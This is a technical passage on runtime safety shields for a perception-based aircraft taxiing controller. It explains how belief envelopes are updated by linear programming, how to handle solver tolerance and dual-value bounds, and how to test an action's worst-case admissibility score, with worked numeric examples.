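Constraints that link the error rates of different states can make a convex set of beliefs non-convex after one update. Suppose state 3 has a predicted probability of ½, and the other ½ is split between states 1 and 2 in an unknown proportion. The observed output has probability x in state 1, 1 − x in state 2 and 1 in state 3, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. If state 1 has the full ½ and x = 1, the new belief is (½, 0, ½). If state 2 has it and x = 0, the new belief is (0, ½, ½).

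The midpoint (¼, ¼, ½) is impossible. The products for states 1 and 2 would both have to be ¼, and since neither state has more than ½, both x and 1 − x would have to be at least ½. So x would have to be ½, and each state would then need all of the ½ that the two share. Scarbro and Mangal note that their method extends to perception models with linked constraints, and their remark about convexity is correct for those models.

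A table that stays fixed over several steps can have the same effect, even with a separate interval for each state. Suppose the only unknown rate is x, the probability of "centred" in the right band, and the network outputs "centred" twice. The product for a path contains x² if the plane was in the right band both times, x if it drifted from the right band to the far-right band in between, and no x if it stayed in the centre band. If these are the only three possible paths, the beliefs trace a curve as x varies, and the straight line between two points on the curve leaves the set. Under the step-varying reading, x can differ between the two outputs, which fills in the missing points.

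### Too many corners

One way to track a convex set with flat faces is to store its corners, since the worst-case score always occurs at a corner and every corner of the updated set comes from a corner of the old one. But there can be far too many corners for this to be practical.

Each new corner combines an old corner with a choice, for every state, between the lower and upper end of the error rate's interval. Suppose the shield starts from a single belief, the plane could be in any of the 15 non-failure states, and every interval for the output that arrives has two different, positive ends. Then there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose the ends. Choosing all the lower ends or all the upper ends gives a belief inside the set, but after a single output the other 32,766 choices each give a corner.

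The same set needs only 210 inequalities, each of which limits the ratio between the probabilities of two states, so inequalities look like the better way to store it. However, Junges and colleagues say it is unclear whether a short list of inequalities for the exact set can be found and updated efficiently at every step.

They also prove that the number of corners can grow exponentially, even in very simple systems. Their example has a starting state and n pairs of states, each with a "low" and a "high" member, for 2n + 1 states. The system enters each pair with probability 1/n, and an unknown choice decides which member it lands in. The observations give no information about these choices. Every combination of low and high gives a different corner, so there are 2ⁿ corners, which is more than a million for a system with 20 pairs (41 states).

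Dropping corners that look harmless saves memory but can make a monitor underestimate the worst-case risk, as Junges and colleagues show by extending the example. Later observations correspond to one member of each pair. The probability in that member moves to a state with risk 1, and the probability in the other member moves to a harmless state. Before this happens, every corner has a risk of zero, so the monitor has no basis for choosing which ones to keep. With three pairs, suppose it drops the corner "high, low, low" and the later observations correspond to those members. The true worst-case risk is 1, but none of the remaining corners gives a risk above 2/3. The same can happen with any other corner.

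Rounding small probabilities down to zero is no safer. In another of their examples, one possible belief assigns probability ¼ to a state, and the next observation can occur only if the system was in that state. A monitor that rounded the ¼ to zero would treat the observation as impossible. Junges and colleagues show that the resulting error in the estimated risk has no upper bound. Rounding is safe if it only enlarges the set of beliefs, but then the error grows over time.

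### Unrolling the history

Junges and colleagues avoid using corners by reprocessing the whole history each time. Their algorithm makes a separate copy of every state for each time step. After the last step, each state leads to a bad outcome with a probability equal to its risk. Whenever a path disagrees with the actual observations, the algorithm sends it back to the start, which has the same effect as discarding it and trying again. The highest probability of reaching the bad outcome is then the worst-case risk given the observations, and a linear program can find it in polynomial time.

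In the tests, both methods had one second to respond to each observation. On a simple version of the airport problem, the method that stores corners finished all 50 runs and kept only four or five corners on average after 100 observations. When the sensor had a hidden state, this method finished none of the 50 runs, while unrolling finished all 50 with 100 observations each. The number of corners can therefore stay small, but this is hard to rely on.

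Unrolling needs memory at least proportional to the length of the history, and it also gets slower as the history grows. On the largest airport problem, the exact solver finished only 11 of the 50 runs at 500 observations, although a faster iterative solver finished all of them. This may not matter for a short run, since twenty steps with TaxiNet's 16 states would need only 320 copies, and a shield could also put its whole history into one linear program. However, unrolling does not provide the fixed reading, because the choices can differ between copies of the same state at different times, and requiring them to match would mean the problem was no longer a linear program.

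For a machine that runs for hours, the shield needs a fixed-size summary of the set of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal replace the exact set with one that contains it and is described by the same number of inequalities at every step.

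## Updating the belief envelope by linear programming

Scarbro and Mangal's shield stores the belief envelope as a template polytope. The builder fixes a list of directions before the run, and after every output the shield records how far the set of beliefs extends in each direction. A direction c is a list of weights, one per state, and the extent is the largest value of the weighted sum c·b over all beliefs b in the set. Scarbro and Mangal use the simplest template, in which each direction gives one state a weight of 1 or −1 and every other state a weight of 0. The extents then give the highest and lowest probability of each state, so the envelope is a box restricted to beliefs whose entries sum to 1.

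The idea of fixing the directions in advance comes from software verification. *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* (Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna) uses it to find linear relationships between a program's variables that hold on every run. An analysis that allows arbitrary polyhedra can need exponential time and memory. With fixed directions, each operation becomes a series of linear programs, and the total work stays polynomial.

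In symbols, the envelope is the set of beliefs b that satisfy

A b ≤ d, b ≥ 0 and Σ b_s = 1.

Each row of the matrix A is one direction, and the matching entry of d is the extent in that direction. A stays fixed throughout the run, and each update computes a new d.

### The four steps

An update starts from the current envelope, the agent's action a, and the new output o. Its first three steps are the ordinary belief update with unknown error rates, and the fourth turns the result back into an envelope.

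1. **Predict.** For a belief b in the envelope, compute y = Tᵀb. T is the transition matrix for action a, with the current state as its row and the next state as its column, so y_s is the probability of being in state s after the action.
2. **Weight.** Let w_s be the unknown rate at which state s produces the output o. Multiply to get u_s = y_s w_s.
3. **Normalise.** Divide by the total η = Σ u_s, called the evidence, which is the probability of the output under this belief and these rates. The new belief is b′_s = u_s/η.
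4. **Project.** For each direction c, find the largest value of c·b′ over every belief b in the old envelope and every allowed choice of rates. These values form the new d.

The bounds on w_s come from the confidence intervals, but the shield can often tighten them because each state's output probabilities sum to 1:

w⁻_s = max{ Z⁻(o|s), 1 − Σ Z⁺(o′|s) }

w⁺_s = min{ Z⁺(o|s), 1 − Σ Z⁻(o′|s) }

Both sums run over the other outputs o′. For example, if the other outputs together have a probability of at most 0.3, then o must have a probability of at least 0.7, even if its own interval starts lower.

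The first envelope contains the initial belief, and step 4 keeps every belief that the update can produce, so by induction the envelope always contains every belief in the exact set. If even one update drops a belief, this argument fails for the rest of the run.

Step 1 is linear, but step 2 multiplies two unknowns and step 3 divides by a third unknown. A linear program cannot contain either operation, so Scarbro and Mangal use a standard technique to handle each one.

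### Replacing the product with inequalities

McCormick's method, from 1976, replaces a product of two bounded unknowns with four linear inequalities. Suppose y_s lies between L_s and U_s. Then (y_s − L_s)(w_s − w⁻_s) cannot be negative, because neither factor is. Multiplying out and writing u_s for y_s w_s gives the first inequality below, and the other three ways of pairing the bounds give the rest. Leaving out the subscript s:

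- u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻
- u ≥ w⁺y + Uw − Uw⁺
- u ≤ w⁻y + Uw − Uw⁻
- u ≤ w⁺y + Lw − Lw⁺

Every true product satisfies all four, but so do some values of u that are not the product of y and w. Wider bounds allow more of these values. This is why *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), which uses the same relaxation on uncertain transition probabilities, first solves extra linear programs to tighten the bounds. Scarbro and Mangal also solve two small programs per state to find the smallest L_s and largest U_s that the current envelope allows.

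They describe the result as a conservative relaxation, but for this update the relaxation is exact. Step 4 never uses w itself, only u, so the question is which values of u are possible for a given y. Probabilities are non-negative, so L ≥ 0. The first inequality says that u is at least w⁻y + L(w − w⁻), which is at least w⁻y. The fourth says that u is at most w⁺y − L(w⁺ − w), which is at most w⁺y. The four inequalities therefore imply

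w⁻_s y_s ≤ u_s ≤ w⁺_s y_s.

These same bounds described the exact products in the earlier proof of convexity, so every u_s that the relaxation admits is a true product for some allowed rate.

A builder can therefore leave w out of the program and replace McCormick's four inequalities per state with these two. The builder also no longer needs the bounds L_s and U_s or the programs that compute them.

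This argument depends on each state having its own error rate. If two states shared one unknown rate, both products would contain the same w, and the u in one state could require a high w while the u in the other required a low one. *On the convexification of a bilinearly constrained set with a common variable* (2026) shows that relaxing such products one at a time can lose accuracy. A builder who adds constraints linking the error rates of different states should keep w in the program and compute tight bounds on y.

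### Removing the division

The Charnes–Cooper change of variables, from 1962, removes the division by rescaling everything. Let t = 1/η, and define b̃ = t b and ũ = t u. Then ũ_s = u_s/η, so ũ is the new belief itself, and c·ũ is an ordinary weighted sum. Multiplying the other constraints by t keeps them linear. With w eliminated, the program for one direction is:

- maximise c·ũ
- subject to A b̃ ≤ t d, b̃ ≥ 0 and Σ b̃_s = t
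- w⁻_s ỹ_s ≤ ũ_s ≤ w⁺_s ỹ_s for every state s, where ỹ = Tᵀb̃
- Σ ũ_s = 1.

Dividing b̃ by t recovers the old belief that leads to the maximum. To find the smallest value of c·ũ, the shield maximises −c·ũ and negates the result.

Statements of the method usually require the denominator to be strictly positive everywhere, as *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer* (2017) does in a statistical application. The shield can't always meet this condition, because if an output never appeared for a state, the lower bound on its probability in that state is zero. Some beliefs and rates in the envelope may then give the output no probability. The program still works as long as at least one choice of belief and rates gives the output positive probability. If t were zero, b̃ and therefore ũ would be zero, and the entries of ũ could not sum to 1. The program therefore excludes only combinations under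 which the output could not have occurred.

Zero lower bounds can still make the new envelope nearly useless. If an output never appeared in the data for any of the states the plane might be in, its probability has a lower bound of zero in each of them. A state with a predicted probability of only 0.001 could then end up with probability 1, because the other states might never produce this output. One such output removes what the history had established about which of these states is likely. This results from the intervals, not from an error in the linear program. Merging rare outputs into a single category before counting would help, since the merged category is more likely to have a positive lower bound in at least one state.

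### A two-state example

Scarbro and Mangal give a small example to check an implementation against. There are two states, the action changes nothing, and the current envelope puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception has two outputs, o and "other", with these intervals:

| True state | Z(o given state) | Z(other given state) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
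| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Suppose the output o arrives. In state 1, the other output has a probability between 0.10 and 0.30. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of o must be between 0.70 and 0.90, which is a narrower range than the interval given for o. The same step narrows the probability of o in state 2 to between 0.20 and 0.40.

Since the action changes nothing, y = b, and the new probability of state 1 is

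b′₁ = b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂).

This rises with b₁ and w₁ and falls with w₂, so the extremes are easy to find by hand.

| | Lowest b′₁ | Highest b′₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Old belief (b₁, b₂) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Rates (w₁, w₂) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Products (u₁, u₂) | (0.28, 0.24) | (0.54, 0.08) |
| Evidence η | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Scale t = 1/η | 25/13 | 50/31 |
| Scaled old belief b̃ | (10/13, 15/13) | (30/31, 20/31) |
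| New belief ũ | (7/13, 6/13) | (27/31, 4/31) |

The probability of state 1 in the new envelope therefore lies between 7/13 ≈ 0.538 and 27/31 ≈ 0.871. Without the tightening step, the interval would run from 0.464 to 0.934, which is 41% wider.

The upper end follows from the program's constraints, which imply that ũ₁ ≤ 0.9 b̃₁, b̃₁ ≤ 1.5 b̃₂ and b̃₂ ≤ 5 ũ₂. Together these give ũ₁ ≤ 6.75 ũ₂. Since ũ₁ and ũ₂ sum to 1, ũ₁ is at most 6.75/7.75 = 27/31.

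### What an update costs

The shield solves one linear program per direction. A box template has two directions for each of the n states, so for TaxiNet's 16 states the shield solves 32 programs after every output. In Scarbro and Mangal's formulation, each program has four unknowns per state (b, y, w and u) and one for the scale. The formulation also requires 32 small programs to compute the bounds L_s and U_s. The table compares it with two smaller formulations that give the same answers.

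| Formulation | Programs per update | Variables in each | Inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarbro and Mangal | 32, plus 32 small ones | 65 | 224 |
| Without w, and with y written in terms of b | 32 | 33 | 64 |
| With the worst rates filled in | 32 | 17 | 32 |

The count for Scarbro and Mangal includes upper and lower limits on every variable, which become full inequalities after scaling. The counts in the other two rows leave out the simple requirement that variables be non-negative.

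The last row applies to a box, where the worst rates are known in advance. The probability of state i is highest when its own rate is at the upper bound and every other rate is at the lower bound, and lowest when these are reversed. Once the shield has filled in these rates, only b̃ and t are unknown.

For a box template, the shield can even do without a linear-programming solver. To find out whether the probability of state i can reach some value v, rearrange the ratio so that the question becomes whether

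(1 − v) w⁺_i y_i − v Σ w⁻_j y_j

can be zero or more, where the sum runs over the states j other than i. Since y is linear in b, this expression is a weighted sum of the entries of b. To maximise it over a box, give every state its lowest allowed probability, then hand out what remains to the states with the largest weights until each reaches its upper limit. The shield can then narrow down v by repeated halving, and about 30 rounds locate the maximum to within a billionth. *The Charnes–Cooper Transformation and Fractional Programs with Convex Polynomials* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which one family of methods solves a sequence of simpler problems and Charnes–Cooper solves a single larger one.

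The halving method could make the envelope practical for larger models. Scarbro and Mangal found the envelope impractical for their largest benchmark, which has 344 states and would need 688 programs of 1,377 variables each. With only a few possible next states per action, the halving method would take roughly a hundred million basic operations per update. An ordinary processor should do that in under a second, although a builder would have to test it.

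### Boxes and richer templates

The product and the division are exact, so each new bound is as tight as the old envelope allows. The template causes all the loss of accuracy, which carries over into the next update.

Suppose that four positions are equally likely, the plane stays where it is, and the output that arrives has a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 in each position. An action is allowed only in the first two positions. Their combined probability is lowest, at 1/3, when both have a rate of 0.2 and the other two have a rate of 0.4. The box only limits each position's probability to between 1/7 and 2/5, so it contains a belief with 1/7 in each of the first two positions, for a total of 2/7. No choice of rates produces this belief, because the first position's probability can fall to 1/7 only if the second position's rate is 0.4.

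| | Exact minimum | Box |
|---|---|---|
| After one output | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| After a second output with the same rates | 0.200 | 0.154 |

Adding one direction to the template fixes this example. If the shield also records the lowest combined probability of the first two positions, it gets the exact minimum both times. In general, a builder can add one direction for each action, with equal weights on all the states where the state-based shield allows that action. TaxiNet has three actions, so this adds three programs to the 32. They seem well worth adding, since these sums decide whether the shield admits an action. With the extra bounds, however, the envelope is no longer a plain box, so the halving method stops working if later updates use them. A builder who wants to keep that method can compute these sums from the previous box and discard them after the admission check.

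More general templates require many more linear programs. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* bounds each variable alone and the sum and difference of every pair. For 16 states, this gives 512 directions, each requiring one linear program per update. Bounding the ratio between the probabilities of each pair of states instead takes 240 programs. Ratio bounds describe the exact set after one update from a single belief, as in the earlier example with 210 inequalities. With ratio bounds, the directions would change from step to step, which Scarbro and Mangal's formulation allows.

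On TaxiNet, the worst-case scores that the box gave to actions averaged about 0.05 below the lowest score among sampled beliefs. The sampling drew new error rates at every step, as the envelope allows. Some of the gap may come from low-scoring beliefs that the sampling missed, and the rest comes from the template. A gap of 0.05 is enough to block an action whose true worst-case score is slightly above the threshold.

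### Mistakes that make the envelope too small

An envelope that is too large costs the agent some freedom, but one that is too small can admit unsafe actions, and nothing in the shield's behaviour need look wrong. These mistakes are easy to make:

- **Using the wrong action.** When the shield replaces the controller's command, the update must use the action that the agent took, not the one that the controller asked for.
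- **Transposing the transition matrix.** Computing Tb instead of Tᵀb runs the motion backwards. A test with the identity matrix, as in the two-state example, can't detect this.
- **Reusing old bounds on y.** If L_s and U_s come from an earlier step, McCormick's inequalities can cut off beliefs that are possible now. The formulation without w avoids this risk.
- **Leaving limits unscaled.** After the Charnes–Cooper step, the entries of b̃ are not probabilities and can exceed 1. In the two-state example, b̃₂ is 15/13 at the lower end. A program that still limits it to 1 returns a lower bound of 0.6 instead of 0.538.
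- **Mishandling a failed solve.** If the solver reports an error or runs out of time, keeping the previous bound is unsafe. The shield can use 1 as the upper bound on a state's probability and 0 as the lower bound, which are always valid.

Using the unscaled limit is a particularly hard mistake to catch because the upper end of the range is still 27/31, so a test that checks only that end would pass.

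### Solver tolerance

A solver can return a bound that is slightly too small even when the linear program is correct, because it works with rounded numbers and stops when the answer is close enough. The open-source solver HiGHS has a default tolerance of 10⁻⁷, according to *Feasibility and optimality* in its documentation. The commercial solver Gurobi has a default of 10⁻⁶, and its *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that this tolerance is absolute, so it does not shrink with the numbers in the problem. Gurobi also treats coefficients below 10⁻¹³ as zero.

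Scarbro and Mangal let the entries of ũ sum to any positive constant κ and then divide them by κ, so the choice of κ affects the size of numerical errors in the probabilities. An error of 10⁻⁶ in one entry of ũ becomes an error of 10⁻⁶ in a probability if κ = 1, but an error of 0.001 if κ = 0.001.

Unlikely outputs can make the computed bound inaccurate even when κ = 1. If the evidence can be as low as 0.0001, the scale t can reach 10,000, and so can the entries of b̃. An error of 10⁻⁷ in the solver's optimality conditions, multiplied by a variable of that size, can shift the bound by 0.001. A smaller tolerance can reduce this error, but *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) shows that the tolerance has to suit the precision of the arithmetic, so a much smaller tolerance also needs more digits.

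For programs this small, the simplex method is a safer choice than PDLP, a solver included in HiGHS. PDLP's results can meet its stopping rule and still have meaningful absolute errors. HiGHS rechecks these results and may downgrade their status from "optimal" to "unknown", so the shield must check the status before using a result.

A more reliable approach is to compute a bound that remains valid even if the solver's answer is slightly off. This requires a proof that the maximum is at most some value, like the chain of inequalities in the two-state example, whereas a feasible point shows only that the maximum is at least some value. The proof can be constructed from the solver's dual values, which are multipliers for the constraints.

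Write the program as maximising c·x subject to Gx ≤ h, with each variable x_j between x⁻_j and x⁺_j. For any non-negative multipliers p, let r = c − Gᵀp. Then

c·x ≤ p·h + Σ max(r_j x⁻_j, r_j x⁺_j).

This holds because c·x equals p·Gx + r·x, and each term is at most the matching term on the right-hand side. If the multipliers are nearly optimal, r is small or multiplies variables already at their limits, and the bound is close to the true maximum. Poor multipliers make the bound loose but still valid. The multiplier for an equality constraint can have either sign. The shield should round upwards when it evaluates the right-hand side.

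Steffy and Wolter describe this correction in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* and credit it to earlier work. Their printed formula swaps the corrections for the upper and lower limits, so copying it can produce invalid bounds. For example, if the problem is to maximise x between 0 and 1 with no other constraints, and the multipliers start at zero, the formula gives an upper bound of 0 instead of 1.

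The correction needs finite limits on every variable because the bound can otherwise be infinite, as *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) points out. In the shield's program, t and each entry of b̃ are at most 1 divided by the smallest possible evidence. If the smallest evidence is zero, there is no finite limit, and the shield has to use the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 or solve the program in exact fractions. The halving method for box templates avoids the problem because it never rescales the beliefs.

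### Testing with sampled beliefs

Any allowed belief outside the envelope proves there is a bug. A test can look for such a belief by simulating a history, starting from the initial belief. At each step, the test picks each state's rate from that state's tightened interval, applies the ordinary belief update, and checks that the result satisfies A b ≤ d. The test's update code should be separate from the shield's code so that the two don't share mistakes.

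Picking the rates at random is a weak test. In the two-state example, drawing the old belief and both rates uniformly would expose the unscaled limit in only about 2% of samples. With 16 states, even a test that picks only interval endpoints has a 1 in 65,536 chance of picking the right one for every state.

A better test uses extreme values. For each state i, it sets that state's rate to its upper bound and all the other rates to their lower bounds, then does the reverse. The old belief should also be an extreme one. The solver's b̃ divided by t is one candidate, but a faulty program may return the wrong belief, so the test should also try corners of the old envelope that it finds independently. In the two-state example, two old beliefs and four pairs of extreme rates make eight cases, which include both 7/13 and 27/31. To check several updates in a row, the test should feed the resulting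 beliefs into the next step and compare them each time with the envelope for the same history.

*Checkification* (2025) supports this kind of testing. It turns the results of static analysers, which infer facts about a program without running it, into checks that run with the program. The checks found bugs in experimental ways of representing sets of values, including polyhedra, but none in the most mature ones. A newly written belief envelope is also experimental.

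## Checking an action against the envelope

To decide whether to admit an action, Scarbro and Mangal's shield combines the envelope with the state-based shield's table. Under a single belief, the action's admissibility score is the total probability of the states where the table allows it. The shield admits the action only if its smallest score across the beliefs in the envelope, the worst-case score, is at least β.

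In the two-state example, the updated envelope puts the probability of state 1 between 7/13 and 27/31. An action allowed only in state 1 has a worst-case score of 7/13, or about 0.538, so a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it.

### The minimum is a linear program

Let v_s be 1 if the table allows the action in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a belief b is then the weighted sum v·b, and the worst-case score is the answer to this program:

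minimise v·b subject to A b ≤ d, b ≥ 0 and Σ b_s = 1.

The program contains no products of unknowns and no division, because the update has already handled both. It has one unknown per state and is much smaller than the update's programs. The shield solves it once per action. The minimum always occurs at a corner of the envelope, as in the earlier triangle example.

Adding beliefs to a set can lower its smallest score but never raise it, so the envelope's extra beliefs can only remove actions.

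### A formula for boxes

If the envelope is a box, the shield can find the worst-case score by adding up a few numbers. Let l_s and u_s be the lower and upper bounds on the probability of state s. Then the worst-case score is the larger of

- the sum of l_s over the allowed states, and
- 1 minus the sum of u_s over the other states.

Neither number can exceed the true minimum, because the allowed states always have at least the sum of their lower bounds and at least 1 minus the sum of the forbidden states' upper bounds. One of the two is always reached by starting every state at its lower bound and giving the remaining probability first to the states where the action is forbidden. If those states can take all of it, the allowed states stay at their lower bounds. Otherwise the forbidden states fill up to their upper bounds, and the rest goes to the allowed states. The argument needs only a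 non-empty box, which means that the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

For example, take four states and an action allowed in the first two:

| State | Action allowed | Lower bound | Upper bound | Single belief | A worst-case belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | No | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
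| 4 | No | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The lower bounds of the allowed states sum to 0.50, and 1 − (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.65. The worst-case score is the larger of these, 0.65. A shield that tracked only the single belief in the table would compute 0.80. With β = 0.75, that shield would admit the action, but the envelope shield would block it.

The action's worst-case score is 0.65, but its highest score in the same box is 0.90, because the two forbidden states have a combined probability of at least 0.10. The worst-case score therefore doesn't mean that the action is probably unsafe. Both scores are worth logging. If even the highest is below β, the action fails under every belief in the envelope. If only the lowest is below β, the shield is blocking the action because it has too little information, and better perception data might change the result.

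### Graded weights

The weights can be graded instead of just 0 or 1. Junges and colleagues give each state a graded risk, such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps, and a shield can grade safety in the same way. Let g_s be the probability that the action keeps the agent in the safe set C from state s. Then the minimum of g·b over the envelope is the lowest probability of being in C after the next step under any belief b in the envelope.

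For a box, the shield again starts every state at its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the states with the smallest weights first. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the weights in the example are 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, so the table still allows the action only in the first two states. The worst-case belief is the one in the table's last column, and the least probability of staying in C is

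0.30 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.7525.

The 0-or-1 weights would give a lower bound of only 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 on this probability, because they count state 3 as a complete failure even though the action is safe there more often than not.

The test with graded weights and threshold βγ admits every action that the original test admits with threshold β, because g_s is at least γ in every allowed state. It may also admit others. Both tests ensure that the agent stays in C for the next step with probability at least βγ. In the example βγ is 0.675, so the graded test admits the action and the original test blocks it. The graded test seems the better choice wherever the transition probabilities are reliable. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, every action has one certain result, so the graded weights would all be 0 or 1.

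Weights that cover more future steps can overstate the agent's chance of survival if they are calculated as though the agent could see the hidden state. Suppose an agent will soon have to choose between two doors, and the hidden state determines which one is safe. An agent that could see the state would always survive, so the calculation gives both states a weight of 1. The real agent may have to guess, and then its chance of survival is one half.

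### A test that is not linear

Some plausible tests are not weighted sums, such as admitting an action if the table allows it in the most likely state. Suppose the action is allowed in states 1 and 2 but not in state 3. The beliefs (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) both pass, but their midpoint, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), fails because state 3 is the most likely. Checking only the corners of an envelope is therefore not enough for this test.

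A linear score avoids this problem. In the example, it is 0.6 for all three beliefs. The shield can still run the most-likely-state test by solving a separate linear program for each forbidden state, to check whether the envelope contains a belief where that state is at least as likely as every other. But this would still be a poor safety test, because it ignores the probability of the other forbidden states.

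### A proof that the score is high enough

For envelopes other than boxes, the shield needs a solver, and solver errors could let an unsafe action through. If a solver stopped early in the four-state example and returned the belief (0.45, 0.35, 0.12, 0.08), the shield would use 0.80 as the worst-case score instead of 0.65.

As with the update, the solver's dual values provide a bound in the safe direction. Choose any non-negative multipliers p, one for each row of A. Then every belief in the envelope satisfies

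v·b = (v + Aᵀp)·b − p·(A b) ≥ min_s (v + Aᵀp)_s − p·d.

The inequality holds for two reasons. First, the entries of b sum to 1, so (v + Aᵀp)·b is a weighted average of the entries of v + Aᵀp and can't be below the smallest of them. Second, A b is at most d, so p·(A b) is at most p·d. The best multipliers make the right-hand side equal to the true minimum, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

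In the four-state example, the best multipliers are 1 for the upper bounds on states 3 and 4, and 0 for every other bound. This makes every entry of v + Aᵀp equal to 1, and the bound is 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65. If the solver returned 0.99 instead of 1 for both multipliers, the bound would be 0.6435, which is slightly lower but still valid. The shield should compute this bound with downward rounding and compare it with β, instead of using the value the solver reports. Unlike the correction for the update, this correction always gives a finite bound, because the program works with ordinary beliefs.

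The multipliers also help explain why the shield blocked an action. In the example, lowering the upper bound on state 3 or 4 by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.01, while small changes to the other bounds would have no effect. For the action to pass at β = 0.75, the two upper bounds would have to fall by a total of 0.10.

### Lower expectations

The belief envelope is what statisticians call a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The worst-case score is a lower expectation, the smallest average of a quantity over that set. Here the quantity is 1 where the action is allowed and 0 elsewhere. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives these definitions and notes that linear programming can compute lower expectations efficiently.

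Peter Walley developed the standard theory in 1991 in terms of betting. A lower prevision is the highest price that someone would pay for an uncertain reward. Someone whose beliefs matched the four-state box would pay up to 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if the action is allowed in the true state. According to *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Walley showed that mutually consistent prices are always the lower expectations of some set of distributions. This supports using the minimum over the envelope, because anyone who sets consistent prices behaves as though they were computing such a minimum.

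The box formula comes from the theory of probability intervals. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) credits de Campos, Huete and Moral with the conditions under which a list of lower and upper bounds is consistent and tight, meaning that some distribution reaches each bound. It adds that such bounds determine the lowest probability of any group of states. In the simplest case, given in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022), the lowest probability of being in any state other than x is 1 minus the upper bound on the probability of x.

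### Checking inside the update

An updated box contains beliefs that the update can't produce. The shield can exclude them from the current decision by minimising the score, v·ũ, within the update's linear program. This takes one program per action and is the same calculation as for the extra template directions suggested for the update, except that the shield doesn't store the result.

Suppose that four states are equally likely and the action taken changes nothing. The output that arrives has a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 in each of the two allowed states, and 0.1 to 0.4 in each of the other two. The allowed states have the lowest combined probability when their rates are both 0.5 and the others are both 0.4:

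(0.5 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.556.

The box gives a lower figure. Each forbidden state's probability can reach 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.267, so the box formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.267 = 0.467. (The lower bounds of the allowed states sum to only 0.455.) But the two forbidden states can't both reach 0.267, because one reaches it only if the other's rate is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the box blocks an action that the direct check admits.

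The shield can also make this check without a solver. If u is the belief before normalisation, the score v·u/Σ u_s is at least β exactly when Σ (v_s − β) u_s is not negative. Allowed states add positive terms to this sum and forbidden states add negative ones, so the worst rates are the lower bounds for allowed states and the upper bounds for forbidden ones. This rearrangement is Walley's generalised Bayes' rule. *Efficient Computation of Updated Lower Expectations for Imprecise Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Chains* (Krak, De Bock and Siebes, 2017) uses it to find a lower expectation by bisection. A shield that only compares the score with β can skip the bisection and test that one value.

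### Checking the whole history at once

The direct check still starts from a box that earlier updates have made too large. To avoid this loss as well, the shield can put the entire history into one program. Let x₀ be the initial belief b₀ multiplied by an unknown scale t, and let x_k be the unnormalised belief after k outputs. For a history with H outputs, the program is:

- minimise v·x_H
- subject to x₀ = t b₀ and t ≥ 0
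- w⁻_k,s y_k,s ≤ x_k,s ≤ w⁺_k,s y_k,s for every step k and state s, where y_k = T_kᵀ x_k−1
- Σ x_H,s = 1, where the sum runs over the states s.

T_k is the transition matrix for the action before output k, and w⁻_k,s and w⁺_k,s are the tightened bounds on that output's probability in state s. The program needs to normalise only once, at the end, because scaling a belief before an update scales the result by the same constant. Every x_k between its bounds corresponds to some allowed choice of rates, as the proof of convexity showed for a single step. The program's answer is therefore the exact worst case under the step-varying reading.

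If the output in the four-state example arrives a second time, the methods move further apart:

| | After one output | After two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.556 | 0.610 |
| Direct check from the latest box | 0.556 | 0.522 |
| Update the box, then check it | 0.467 | 0.418 |

The second output is further evidence that the true state is an allowed one, because its lowest probability in any allowed state is higher than its highest probability in any other state. The exact score therefore rises, but both methods that use the box give lower scores than before.

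Each step adds one variable and two inequalities per state to the program. For TaxiNet's 16 states and a run of 20 steps, it has 321 variables and 640 inequalities, not counting the non-negativity constraints. The scale t is 1 divided by the probability of the whole history. If each of the 20 outputs had a probability of 0.2, t would be about 10¹⁴, too large for a solver with ordinary tolerances. Multiplying all the rate bounds for a step by the same constant keeps the numbers manageable without changing the answer.

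Walley's rule offers a way to avoid the solver here too, by working backwards from the latest output:

1. Give each allowed state the value 1 − β and every other state the value −β.
2. Multiply each positive value by the lower bound on the latest output's probability in that state, and each negative value by the upper bound.
3. Replace each state's value by the average value of the next state, using the transition probabilities of the action that came before the output.
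4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier output. Then average the values over the initial belief, and admit the action if the result is not negative.

In the earlier example with conflicting outputs, the plane is in the right band with probability 0.95 and in the far-right band with probability 0.05, and the network outputs "right", then "far right". The plane stays in its band throughout, so step 3 changes nothing. The action to check is steering right, which is allowed only in the right band, and β is 0.85.

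| | Right band | Far-right band |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| After the output "far right" | × 0.1 = 0.015 | × 0.7 = −0.595 |
| After the output "right" | × 0.8 = 0.012 | × 0.4 = −0.238 |
| Times the initial belief | 0.0114 | −0.0119 |

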